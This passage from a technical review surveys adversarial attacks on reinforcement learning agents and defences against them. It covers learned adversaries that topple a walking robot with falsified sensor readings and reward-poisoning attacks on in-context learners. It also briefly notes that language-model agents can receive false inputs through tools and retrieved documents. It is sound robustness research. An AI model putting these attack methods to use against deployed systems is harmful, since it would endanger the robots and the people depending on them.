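Shi and colleagues limited the falsified errors to sizes that a robot might meet in ordinary use. They compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the largest errors were almost 3°. Errors are usually larger on slippery or uneven ground. They conclude that the risk of such failures in normal operation is "non-negligible", but do not estimate its probability. An occasional error of 3° is much more likely than a series of errors that happens to fit the robot's movements and commands.

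An unrestricted adversary tends to jump between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensors rarely do. To make the attacks smoother, the training penalises an upper bound on how strongly the adversary's outputs can react to changes in its inputs. The bound is the product of the maximum amplification of each layer in the adversary's network. For example, if two layers can amplify a change by at most 2 and 3 times, together they can amplify it by at most 6 times.

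The adversary loses a point for every step on which the robot stays up. It also earns small rewards for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors, and these guide its learning before it has caused its first fall. In most adversarial training, the adversary instead gains whatever the robot loses. With that reward, the adversary did not learn to make the robot fall, because a fall ends the episode and the robot then stops losing points. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points per step for walking clumsily. An adversary that keeps it walking clumsily for 100 steps earns 50 points, while one that topples it after 10 steps earns 5.

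Whether this matters depends on the robot's reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also trains an adversary against a simulated ANYmal, but sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the robot's. The robot is rewarded for forward speed, with a small penalty for motor force, so when it falls it loses nearly all the reward it could still have earned.

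### The simple controller: 1,000 random trials without a fall

In the first experiment, the robot used the simple controller to walk forwards at 0.4 m/s on flat simulated ground while horizontal forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis pushed its body. Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes that changed direction every two seconds, and single impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same limit on force, made the robot fall every time.

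The two results are compatible. After 1,000 random trials without a fall, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such trials would end in a fall. But suppose, for illustration, that a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of four directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million trials. An adversary can find it much sooner because it learns from pushes that almost make the robot fall.

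The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of using a learned adversary. The standard tests changed the force at most once every two seconds, while the adversary could change it 50 times a second, so the tests could not have produced many of the adversary's force sequences. Random pushes that changed as quickly would have been a fairer comparison. In a related experiment, a controller trained with domain randomisation, in the form of random pushes that changed five times a second, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without the pushes, but a learned adversary still made it fall.

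People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple controller, using joysticks to control the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds under their attacks. An adversary without access to the joint readings, and limited to five changes a second to match the speed of human hands, toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds, but it had been trained in simulation for far longer than five minutes.

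### The challenge controller: weak disturbances in combination

In simulation, false commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3° made the robot fall when it used the challenge controller. The same attack destabilised the real robot, although a safety stop ended the test before the robot hit the floor. Shi and colleagues omitted forces on the feet from this comparison because they could not reproduce them accurately on the real robot. The agreement between simulation and hardware matters because the attack might have worked only by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. But the hardware test is a demonstration and does not give a failure rate.

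When they scaled the same attack down to orientation errors of at most 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. An adversary trained from the start with that limit might find a different sequence that makes the robot fall, so the result does not show that 2° is safe.

Within the limits, adversaries that used only commands, only orientation errors or only forces on the feet failed, while those that combined any two or all three succeeded. The controller would therefore have passed tests that applied each kind of disturbance separately.

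The paper does not explain why the combinations work. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites it as evidence that attackers can exploit the moments in a stride when the robot is least stable. That is plausible, since the adversary received the phase of the gait as an input, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether the timing mattered. They found that the adversary could use the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall, while on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot.

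Conventional controllers can have similar weaknesses. The same kind of attack toppled a simulated robot whose controller plans its steps with equations of motion. Han and Kim attack standard drone autopilots with a learned adversary.

### Attack, repair and renewed attack

Shi and colleagues trained the challenge controller further in simulation to repair it. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing an adversary that used all three channels, and otherwise faced the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because the adversary topples the robot so easily that frequent attacks would make the controller too cautious. GRAM trains its fallback with a similar adversary.

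They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller, but none made it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also stayed up under the renewed attacks while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance, the repaired one recovered. In normal walking on four kinds of terrain, the repair changed the average error in following the commanded speed by no more than 0.008 m/s.

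A repair may fix only the weakness that one adversary has found. Shi and colleagues trained a simple controller with pushes mainly from the front and back. The first adversary made it fall by pushing from the left. After a repair, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes from the right. A further repair made it more resistant to pushes from both sides.

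Each adversary tends to settle on a single strategy, but changing its rewards produced other failures, such as the body hitting a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its limit. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead chooses test scenarios to cover different kinds of failure. Limited to 30 tests on a four-legged robot, its method found more varied failures than random testing or an earlier search method, though this result is based on only two runs.

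### Why a failed attack is not proof

An unsuccessful attack can mean that the controller is robust or that the adversary has not learned well. In the experiments on the adversary's reward, three of the five reward designs produced a fall and two did not, so someone who tried only those two might have concluded that the controller was safe. The renewed attacks also covered only certain channels. Shi and colleagues never falsified the 208 height readings, which they consider a likely weakness, and they do not guarantee that their method finds every failure.

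A certificate provides a stronger assurance, because it is a calculated lower limit on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies for which this limit holds under larger attacks. The method adds random noise to every reading, which makes the average return change only gradually as an attacker alters the readings. If $\delta_t$ is the change at step *t*, the budget τ limits the whole episode:

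$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2} \le \tau.$$

A sustained attack quickly exceeds such a budget. A 3° error in a single angle for two seconds (100 steps on ANYmal) needs a budget of 30°. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) pursues the same kind of guarantee for policies meant to achieve a good average reward and also avoid bad outcomes.

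*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) runs the calculation in the other direction. It starts from a finished policy and a minimum acceptable return, and finds how much the sensors' behaviour can change before the worst-case return falls below that minimum. Permitting a larger change never raises the worst-case return, so the method can search by repeatedly halving an interval. If the policy tolerates a deviation of 2 but not of 3, the next value to check is 2.5. The tests at 2° and 3° could only suggest such a threshold. But the calculation requires a model of the environment and its sensors, and nobody has an exact one for a robot on a wet whiteboard.

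### A belief over the true state

A policy can treat a reading that an attacker may have altered as partial information about the true state. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. It uses a belief over the true states that could have led to the current reading, rather than over contexts as in earlier sections.

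The adversarial counterfactual error is a policy's expected return without an attack minus its expected return with one. Training for the worst possible true state reduces this error but can make the policy too cautious. The belief about the true state gives more weight to states in which the reading would be false and harmful, without assuming that the worst one is true.

The better of the paper's two versions, A3B, considers states within a distance ε of the reading, where ε is the assumed attack budget. For each candidate state it asks how much the reading would change the policy's choice of action, compared with the most damaging false reading an attacker could have produced there. A high ratio makes the candidate more suspicious. Let $s_o$ be the reading, ν(*s*) the most damaging reading from state *s*, and *D* a measure of the difference between two distributions over actions. The score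 and the belief are

$$z(s) = \frac{D(\pi(s_o)\,\Vert\,\pi(s))}{D(\pi(\nu(s))\,\Vert\,\pi(s))}, \qquad b(s) = \frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z(s')}}.$$

Suppose a car's sensor reports a gap of 30 m to the vehicle ahead, but the true gap is either 28 m or 32 m. At 28 m the policy would brake, and a reading of 30 m is almost the most effective one for preventing that, so 28 m gets a score of 0.9. At 32 m the reading hardly changes the policy's action, so 32 m gets a score of 0.1. The belief is then 0.69 for 28 m and 0.31 for 32 m. If keeping the current speed earns 1 point at 30 m or 32 m and nothing at 28 m, its expected value is 1 if the reading is taken as correct, but 0.31 under the belief.

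Training penalises this gap of 0.69. It adds up the gaps expected over the rest of the episode,

$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[\delta(s_o')],$$

and subtracts a multiple of the total from the usual measure of how good the action was. The multiplier sets the balance between return and caution.

Belaire and colleagues prove that the total differs from the true adversarial counterfactual error by at most γ*K*Ξ/(1 − γ). *K* is the highest possible return, and Ξ is an upper bound on the difference between the distribution of the next state according to the reading and the distribution of the next reading according to the belief. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100 and the error bound is 9,900Ξ, so the bound is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01. As with the simulation lemma, the evidence that the method works has to come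 from experiments.

The belief is also not very selective. If ν finds the most damaging reading, the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no candidate can receive more than *e*, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. The belief also depends only on the current reading. If the gap had been 20 m a tenth of a second earlier, a reading of 30 m would be physically implausible, but the main version of A3B would not use that information. An extended version uses several past readings but needs more computation.

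### Results against a planning adversary

Belaire and colleagues tested their policies on simulated robots, Atari games and motorway driving. In one driving task, an attack on each reading lowered the score of ordinary PPO from 24.8 to 13.6. A3B scored 23.8 without the attack and 23.2 with it.

The hardest test on the simulated robots used a learned adversary that planned over the whole episode and had trained for 500 episodes against each finished policy. The table shows average returns under this attack. WocaR trains for the worst case, and RAD minimises a form of regret. Protected prepares several policies and then learns, over 800 complete episodes under attack, which to use.

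| Policy | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
| RAD | 4,233 | 3,864 | 2,403 | 2,756 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
| Protected, no adaptation | 2,331 | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 |
| Protected, with adaptation | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

Among the methods that don't adapt after training, A3B had the highest return under attack on all four robots. Without an attack, its returns were at most 9% below PPO's. Protected did better than A3B on three of the four robots once it could adapt. Belaire and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot crash in hundreds of episodes to learn how to respond to an attacker. However, a machine that can fail safely and try again might still benefit from adaptation.

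None of these tests reproduces ANYmal's problem, because the simulated robots receive their full state as input and have no hidden load or friction to infer. An attacker might also choose readings that each change the action only slightly but together make the robot fall after several strides. A3B would give such readings low scores, because it measures the damage one step at a time.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) suggests that an optimal policy is robust by nature, because the true state and the altered one usually have the same best action. This may hold for most states, but a learned adversary is trained to find the exceptions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) deal with altered actions instead of altered readings. They account for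 the worst disturbance when calculating an action's value, which avoids training a separate adversary.

### Memory and filters under attack

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives some indication of what an attack does to a policy's memory. It attacked four agents that act on camera images and carry an inferred state from one image to the next. The attack was designed to make the state inferred from the image disagree with the state the agent had predicted. The figures below are averages over the four agents on four simulated tasks, where 1 is the highest possible score.

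| Images altered | Score |
|---|---|
| All, with random noise | 0.89 |
| All, with the attack | 0.55 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 |
| Every second image | 0.78 |
| Every fourth image | 0.94 |

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that remain in the memory. That is a likely cause, but early attacks may also do more harm because a robot that falls early stays on the ground after the images return to normal. The last row suggests that three genuine images between attacks are enough to correct most of the error. Across all 20 benchmark tasks, attacks aimed at the inferred state were the most harmful in only 8 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks on the agent's estimate of its return, or on how decisively it acted, were the most harmful in 60.

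*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe et al., 2026) studies attackers who steer a policy towards behaviour of their choice. The paper proves that the policy's sensitivity to altered readings matters most early in an episode, and its defence penalises that sensitivity more heavily in the early steps.

Filtering the readings before they reach the policy takes less work than retraining the policy, but the results are mixed. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested filters on a lunar lander and a simulated car. They measured performance relative to the same policy without an attack or a filter. Under the strongest attack on one lander policy, averaging the last three readings raised performance from 0.59 to 0.75. On a driving policy that the same attack did not harm, the averaging lowered performance from 1.00 to 0.53, and a detector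 that replaced suspicious readings with earlier ones lowered it to 0.17. In Zhang, Tan and colleagues' tests, image compression and smoothing recovered some of the lost performance, but they recovered less when the attack took the filter into account.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a drone's controller to infer the drone's physical state in a way that resists manipulated sensor data, such as false GPS signals. This protects the inference itself, which is closer to what the challenge controller needs.

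Many evaluations of walking robots still use fixed tests. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 runs each with a strong push, a sudden loss of friction, a 0.3-second loss of perception and a 10 cm drop. After 200 successes, the failure rate for each of these disturbances could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The runs also provide little evidence about a weaker push combined with a small sensor error, the kind of combination that toppled the challenge controller.

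## Falsified rewards at run time: attacking what an in-context learner infers

The attacks on ANYmal falsified what the robot sensed. An attacker can instead falsify the rewards. This would not affect ANYmal, whose controller uses rewards only during training, but it does affect an agent that keeps learning from rewards after deployment.

### Learning with fixed weights

Most reinforcement learning agents learn by changing the weights of their networks. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers in-context reinforcement learning, in which agents improve while their weights stay fixed. Such an agent is usually a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It reads the record of its past actions and rewards, so its choices change as the record grows. Researchers in this field call the record "the context" and the hidden facts about the environment "the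 task". The agent has to infer the task from the context, much as an encoder infers a load from recent joint movements.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each training example consists of a history from some task, a state, and the best action for that state in that task. The network learns to predict the action from the history and the state. When the history leaves several tasks possible, the best prediction divides the probability among their best actions:

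$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_m P(m \mid D)\,\pi^*_m(a \mid s).$$

Here *D* is the history, $P(m \mid D)$ the belief in task *m*, and $\pi^*_m$ the best policy for that task. If the history makes it 80% likely that the first of two slot machines pays more, DPT plays the first one 80% of the time and the other 20%. This strategy is called posterior sampling or, for bandits, Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling if the network fits its training data perfectly.

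DPT matched standard bandit algorithms, although it was not explicitly trained to explore. In Dark Room, a grid where only a hidden goal gives reward, it went straight to the goal if the history contained one step onto it. A single reward can therefore determine which task the agent infers, so a single false one could presumably make it infer the wrong task. Polubarov et al. (2026), in *Vintix II*, have since trained a DPT agent on hundreds of tasks.

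### What a false reward does

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, by Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, studies what happens when an attacker alters the rewards in this history. At each step, the agent sees

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r^\dagger & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *r* is the true reward and $r^\dagger$ the attacker's. The attacker sees the true reward. The agent sees only $\tilde r$ and doesn't know whether anyone is interfering.

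The attack budget limits how often the attacker can act, through the fraction ε, and how much it can change the rewards, through *B*. In the bandit experiments, the basic attacker adds a constant $\phi_i$ to the poisoned rewards of arm *i* (one of the slot machines). It is trained to lower the true reward that the agent collects, with a penalty when $\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$ exceeds *B*.

Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.8 and another has 0.5. If the attacker lowers 40% of the better arm's rewards by 1, its observed average becomes 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which makes it look worse than the other arm. An agent that relies on these averages becomes more confident in the wrong arm with more pulls.

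Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much each false reward misleads the agent. Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the other 0.5, but not which is which, and that rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. A genuine reward of 0.8 from the first arm is evidence that this arm is better, by odds of about 1.6 to 1. If the attacker lowers that reward to −0.2, it becomes evidence that the second arm is better, by odds of 17 to 1. More than five genuine rewards of 0.8 from the first arm are needed to cancel that one false reward.

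Sasnauskas and colleagues cite agents built on language models as a prime example of the wider danger, because outside tools and retrieved documents can put false information into the agents' input. The paper's experiments use only small transformers trained for bandit and navigation tasks.

### Training the attackers and the agent together

The defence, AT-DPT, is an adversarially trained DPT. Training starts with an ordinary pretrained DPT and 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the agent acts in all the tasks while the attackers poison its rewards. The attackers then learn from the true rewards how to do more harm, and the agent learns to predict the action that is actually best from the poisoned history. The designer can supply the correct action during training because they know the training tasks.

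In the bandit experiments, the agent's losses rose sharply in the first rounds and then fell as it adapted. The 20 rounds together took about 0.4 hours of computing, compared with 3.4 hours for pretraining.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the agent learns a corrected version of Bayes' rule that allows for the attack. In the example above, the agent might have learned that attackers lower 40% of the better arm's rewards by 1 and leave the worse arm alone. A reward of −0.2 from the first arm would then be quite likely if that arm is the better one and unlikely if it is the worse one. The same false reward that counted 17 to 1 against the first arm would now count about 6 to 1 in its favour.

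### Five arms and 500 pulls

The main test is a bandit with five arms. Their average rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the agent has 500 pulls. The measure is regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Pulling arms at random gives an average regret of about 167. The attackers poisoned 40% of rewards with a budget of *B* = 3.

The table includes two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. Each also has a version designed to resist corrupted rewards. The random attack shifts each arm's rewards by a random amount.

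| Algorithm | Attackers aimed at AT-DPT | Attackers aimed at the algorithm itself | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 86.0 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Under trained attackers, AT-DPT lost less than half as much as any other algorithm, but without an attack it lost 4.3 more than Thompson sampling. On these figures, AT-DPT is the better choice if more than about one deployment in twenty faces such an attacker.

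The robust algorithms did surprisingly badly. Robust UCB discards the highest 40% and the lowest 40% of each arm's rewards before averaging the rest. Suppose the attacker lowers 40% of the rewards of the 0.8 arm by 3. Robust UCB discards all the false rewards as the lowest 40%, but it also discards the highest 40%, which are all genuine. The remaining rewards are the lowest third of the genuine ones and average about 0.47, so the arm still looks worse than an untouched arm that averages 0.5. Robust Thompson sampling needs an estimate of the total corruption. With the settings its designers recommend, it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, so Sasnauskas and colleagues used a much lower setting that assumes very little corruption.

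The gap was smaller when fewer rewards were false. In a second set of runs, attackers targeting AT-DPT poisoned a tenth of the rewards. Regret was 14.1 for AT-DPT, 18.9 for robust UCB and 27.8 for Thompson sampling.

### Attacks that give the answer away

Under the random attack, AT-DPT had the highest regret in the table and did worse than it did against attackers trained to defeat it. A plausible reason is that it has learned to use patterns in the trained attacks. A trained attacker targets the best arm, so suspicious rewards help identify that arm. An agent that interprets random shifts the same way will be misled about which arm is best, because those shifts are unrelated to it.

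The linear bandit results support this explanation. In a linear bandit, a few hidden numbers determine the average rewards of all the arms, so pulling one arm also provides information about the others. The test used ten arms and two hidden numbers. When attackers aimed at AT-DPT poisoned 40% of rewards, the regret was 2.5 for AT-DPT and 70.3 for DPT. It was about 37 for both LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, and its robust version. AT-DPT's regret was 3.9 without an attack, so it did better under attack, which makes sense if the attack pointed to the best arm. Under a random attack, its regret was 5.3, about the same as LinUCB's.

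Most of AT-DPT's advantage in the table depends on the attackers making large, conspicuous changes. With a budget of 1 instead of 3, an AT-DPT trained for that budget had a regret of 29.3, against 34.3 for Thompson sampling and 37.1 for robust UCB. The smaller alterations harmed AT-DPT no less than the larger ones, but harmed the other algorithms much less. A reward lowered by 3 lies far outside the genuine range, so a trained agent can recognise it, while an algorithm that averages it in performs badly.

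Training on random attacks protected the agent much less than training on learned ones. Against attackers targeting DPT, an agent trained on random attacks had a regret of 40.3, compared with 24.1 for AT-DPT, which was trained on learned attacks, and 59.7 for ordinary DPT.

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each AT-DPT against attackers from a different training run, so it had not met those exact attacks, but those attackers had trained against another copy of the agent. Shi and colleagues tested their repaired walking controller more strictly by training new adversaries against the finished controller.

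### A dark room and coloured boxes

The next two tests involve movement. Darkroom2 is a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2, and episodes last 200 steps. The attacker can add 1 to a reward or subtract 1 from it. Without an attack, DPT collected 306.8 per episode and AT-DPT collected 267.4, about 13% less. When each agent faced an attacker targeting it, DPT collected 143.5 and AT-DPT collected 242.2.

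One attack during training did harm by raising a reward. The attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so DPT saw a reward of 3, which had never appeared in its pretraining. It responded by staying in a cell with a low reward. After the next round of training, the same attack no longer affected it. The failure resembles that of an encoder given a history unlike any in its training.

Natural policy gradient, a conventional learning method, scored 228.9 against attackers targeting it, not far below AT-DPT. But it first trained for 100 episodes in each new grid, while AT-DPT had to infer the task within the episode.

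In Miniworld, the agent sees a room through small camera images and must find out which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. Against attackers aimed at AT-DPT, AT-DPT collected 104.8, DPT 81.2 and PPO, again with 100 episodes of practice, 83.5. Without an attack, they collected 112.7, 110.0 and 123.5, respectively. AT-DPT's scores have margins of error of 16 to 24 points, so these results suggest that the method works with images but do not measure the gain precisely. When the attackers poisoned only a tenth of the rewards, PPO did at least as well as AT-DPT.

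### Attackers that respond to the agent

The attackers discussed so far are fixed, meaning they alter the reward for a given action in a given state the same way throughout an episode. An adaptive attacker uses the history to change its approach as the agent learns. For example, it could leave an arm's rewards alone until the agent begins to prefer that arm, then lower them until the agent stops pulling it. The agent then receives no genuine rewards from that arm that could correct its mistake.

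Sasnauskas and colleagues built such attackers from the same kind of transformer as the agent and trained them for 400 rounds. The table shows regret in the five-armed bandit, again with 40% of rewards poisoned and *B* = 3. The attackers in the first two columns target AT-DPT.

| Algorithm | Adaptive attacker | Fixed attacker | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
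| AT-DPT trained against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| Robust UCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 32.0 | 15.8 |

Training on fixed attackers gave hardly any protection against the adaptive attacker. AT-DPT's regret rose from 22.8 to 88.1, which is no better than that of robust UCB, an untrained rule. Training on adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1.

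This protection increased regret when there was no attack, from 13.8 to 21.3. The higher figure is more than twice the regret of Thompson sampling, though its margin of error is 9.0. If the averages are right, training on adaptive attackers lowers overall regret when more than about 13% of deployments face an adaptive attacker and the rest face none. A designer who expects only fixed attackers should train on those. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on a mix of both kinds but have not tried it.

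An adaptive attacker also needs to falsify far fewer rewards to do harm. When it poisoned only a tenth of them, Thompson sampling's regret was 102.8 (±27), compared with 27.8 under a fixed attacker with the same limit. The frequency of false rewards is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know whether the attacker can respond to the agent. AT-DPT trained on adaptive attackers had a regret of 21.5 in this test.

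### What training cannot fix

AT-DPT needs the optimal action for every training example. This is easy to find in a bandit with known average rewards, but in a large environment the designer may have only a good policy to copy. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the optimal actions with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. Without an attack, it rose from 13.0 to 25.9, worse than every conventional algorithm in the test. A small share of wrong actions does less harm.

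There is also no proof that the alternating training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the attackers nor the agent could do better by changing strategy. The argument that AT-DPT uses a corrected version of Bayes' rule assumes such an equilibrium. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* analyzes a related idea theoretically, but only for classification, where there are no rewards to explore, and for transformers with a single linear layer.

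Some attacks would defeat any agent. Return to the arms that pay 0.8 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two bell curves of possible rewards already share about 62% of their area. An attacker that can choose every false reward freely only has to fill in the other 38% on each side, which it can do if

$$\varepsilon \ge 0.38\,(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \varepsilon \ge 0.28.$$

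Both arms then produce the same distribution of rewards, whichever is better. The task is now non-identifiable, as the peg's size is before the peg touches a box, so neither more pulls nor a better network can help the learner identify the better arm.

At ε = 0.4, such an attacker can hide the difference between any two arms whose averages are less than about 0.58 apart. The best two arms in the five-armed test are only 0.17 apart on average. An attacker that only made those two look alike would impose an average regret of about 40 on any algorithm, and it could easily do so with *B* = 3. AT-DPT's results of 24.2 and 37.1 are both lower. They measure how well it copes with the attackers found in training, which were weaker than the strongest the budget allows. A fixed attacker that adds a constant could never make the arms identical, because it shifts the false rewards without changing the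 shape of their distribution.

### Pretraining on disturbed environments

*Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* reports that, even without an attacker, in-context agents trained on recorded data do worse when the histories they read after deployment differ from those in training. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, address disturbances by including them in pretraining. Their method, ICAG, makes several disturbed versions of every training task and teaches a DPT the best action for each version. Depending on the environment, the disturbance replaces some of the agent's actions, distorts its observations or pushes its body, but it does not falsify the rewards.

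The adversaries in ICAG are fixed from the start and do not learn, so the designer can treat each disturbed version of a task as a separate task and find its best policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues argue that solving a worst-case problem for every task would take too much computation and produce overcautious policies. On a simulated half-cheetah with varying mass and friction, ICAG with ten disturbed versions per task outperformed a transformer that had learned from worst-case policies.

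On a simulated four-legged robot, ICAG scored 172 against an adversary trained to lower its return, compared with 147 for DPT and 144 for QARL, a robust method that trains a separate policy for each task. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as the half-cheetah, where ICAG scored 125 against the adversary and DPT scored 124. Dong and colleagues write that ICAG beat QARL in every evaluation, but in their results QARL scored 186 and ICAG 174 on the easier version of a two-jointed arm task.

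These results don't show whether ICAG would resist false rewards, because the two problems differ in what the agent has to learn. A steady push on a robot is part of its environment, so the best action changes to compensate for it, whereas a false reward changes only the agent's evidence about which action is best. Training on pushes gives an agent no reason to discount the rewards it receives. The method in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) probably has the same limitation. It keeps an agent's accumulated costs within a set limit while the agent adapts, which guards against harm from the agent's own exploration but depends on accurate reports of those costs.

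A second method from Dong and colleagues, ICAA, could reduce AT-DPT's need for optimal actions. The pretrained transformer acts over a series of episodes in each disturbed environment, and its actions in the later, more successful episodes become the training labels for the next version. In the Dark Room tests, repeated rounds improved the agent, though it never did better than ICAG, which learns from optimal actions. Combining ICAA with AT-DPT would require the true rewards, because the designer must know which episodes really succeeded. A simulator can provide these rewards, but records from an attacked system cannot.

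## A pendulum with an unknown weight: staying safe while the context is uncertain

An agent learning on real hardware may break it in a single bad trial, so it needs a limit on the risk of every trial, including those it runs before it knows the context. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) derives such a limit and tests it on a pendulum with an unknown weight.

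In a Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole, hinged freely at the arm's end, balanced upright. Before each experiment, a random number generator sets the context, which is whether the tip of the pole carries no weight, weight 1 or weight 2. Instead of the context, the learning program receives a smartphone photo of the weight, reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels.

The controller multiplies the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole by four numbers, called gains, and adds the results to get the motor command. The program tunes only the gain for the pole's angle. A run counts as a failure if the pole drops.

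### Growing a safe region from one safe setting

The search uses an existing algorithm, SafeOpt, which starts from a gain known to be safe. After each run, it measures how well the pole balanced and how much safety margin was left. A statistical model then predicts the margin at untried gains, with an uncertainty range, and SafeOpt tries a gain only if the whole range is above zero.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 at a gain of 10 and can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of gain. Then all gains between 7 and 13 are safe. If a run at 12 shows a margin of 0.4, the safe region extends to 16. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) used a related method to tune two gains of a real Furuta pendulum. The method started from one safe pair of gains, and after 20 runs the pole swayed much less.

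SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap to reach another safe region. *GoSafe* (2021) also searches globally, and on a real Furuta pendulum it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first.

The safe region of controller gains depends on the weight at the tip of the pole. A heavier weight pulls harder on a tilted pole, so a gain that balances the bare pole may be too weak for weight 2. SafeOpt can learn a separate region for each weight, but it then needs the attached weight as an input.

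### When the photo is enough

A classifier estimates the probability $\hat p_c(y)$ that photo *y* shows weight *c*, using a weighted average over earlier photos in which similar ones count more. Baumann and Schön also derive a limit $\Delta_c(y)$ on the error in this probability. The system accepts weight *c* only if

$$\hat p_c(y) - \Delta_c(y) > p_{\text{safe}}.$$

With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.95 passes if the error limit is 0.10 but not if it is 0.30.

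The error limit allows for three problems: there may be few similar photos, each earlier photo has only a single label, which reveals little about the underlying probability, and some labels may be wrong because they come from the system's own earlier identifications. The term for too few photos is $\sqrt{\Gamma}\,\varrho(y)$, where Γ limits how sharply the true probability can vary between photos, and ϱ(*y*) is close to 1 for a photo unlike any seen before and close to 0 for a familiar one. With Γ = 2, the value used in the experiments, this term alone requires ϱ(*y*) to be below about 0.14 before an estimate can pass a threshold of 0.8.

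The limit here applies to the error itself. GRAM's variance also rises with unfamiliar data, but nobody has proved how that variance relates to the error.

The printed formula needs two corrections. It limits the spread of a 0-or-1 label to 1/4, which is the largest possible variance. It should use the largest possible standard deviation, 1/2, which doubles the part for single labels. The formula also multiplies one of the terms for wrong labels by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of a wrong identification. The intended factor is probably δ, because with 1 − δ the system could never accept a photo.

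### A small experiment when the photo is not enough

If no weight passes the test, the system returns to the starting gain, which is safe with every weight. It adds a chirp, an oscillation of changing frequency, to the motor command and records how the pendulum moves. It then compares this recording *X* with a stored recording $X_c$ for each weight, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

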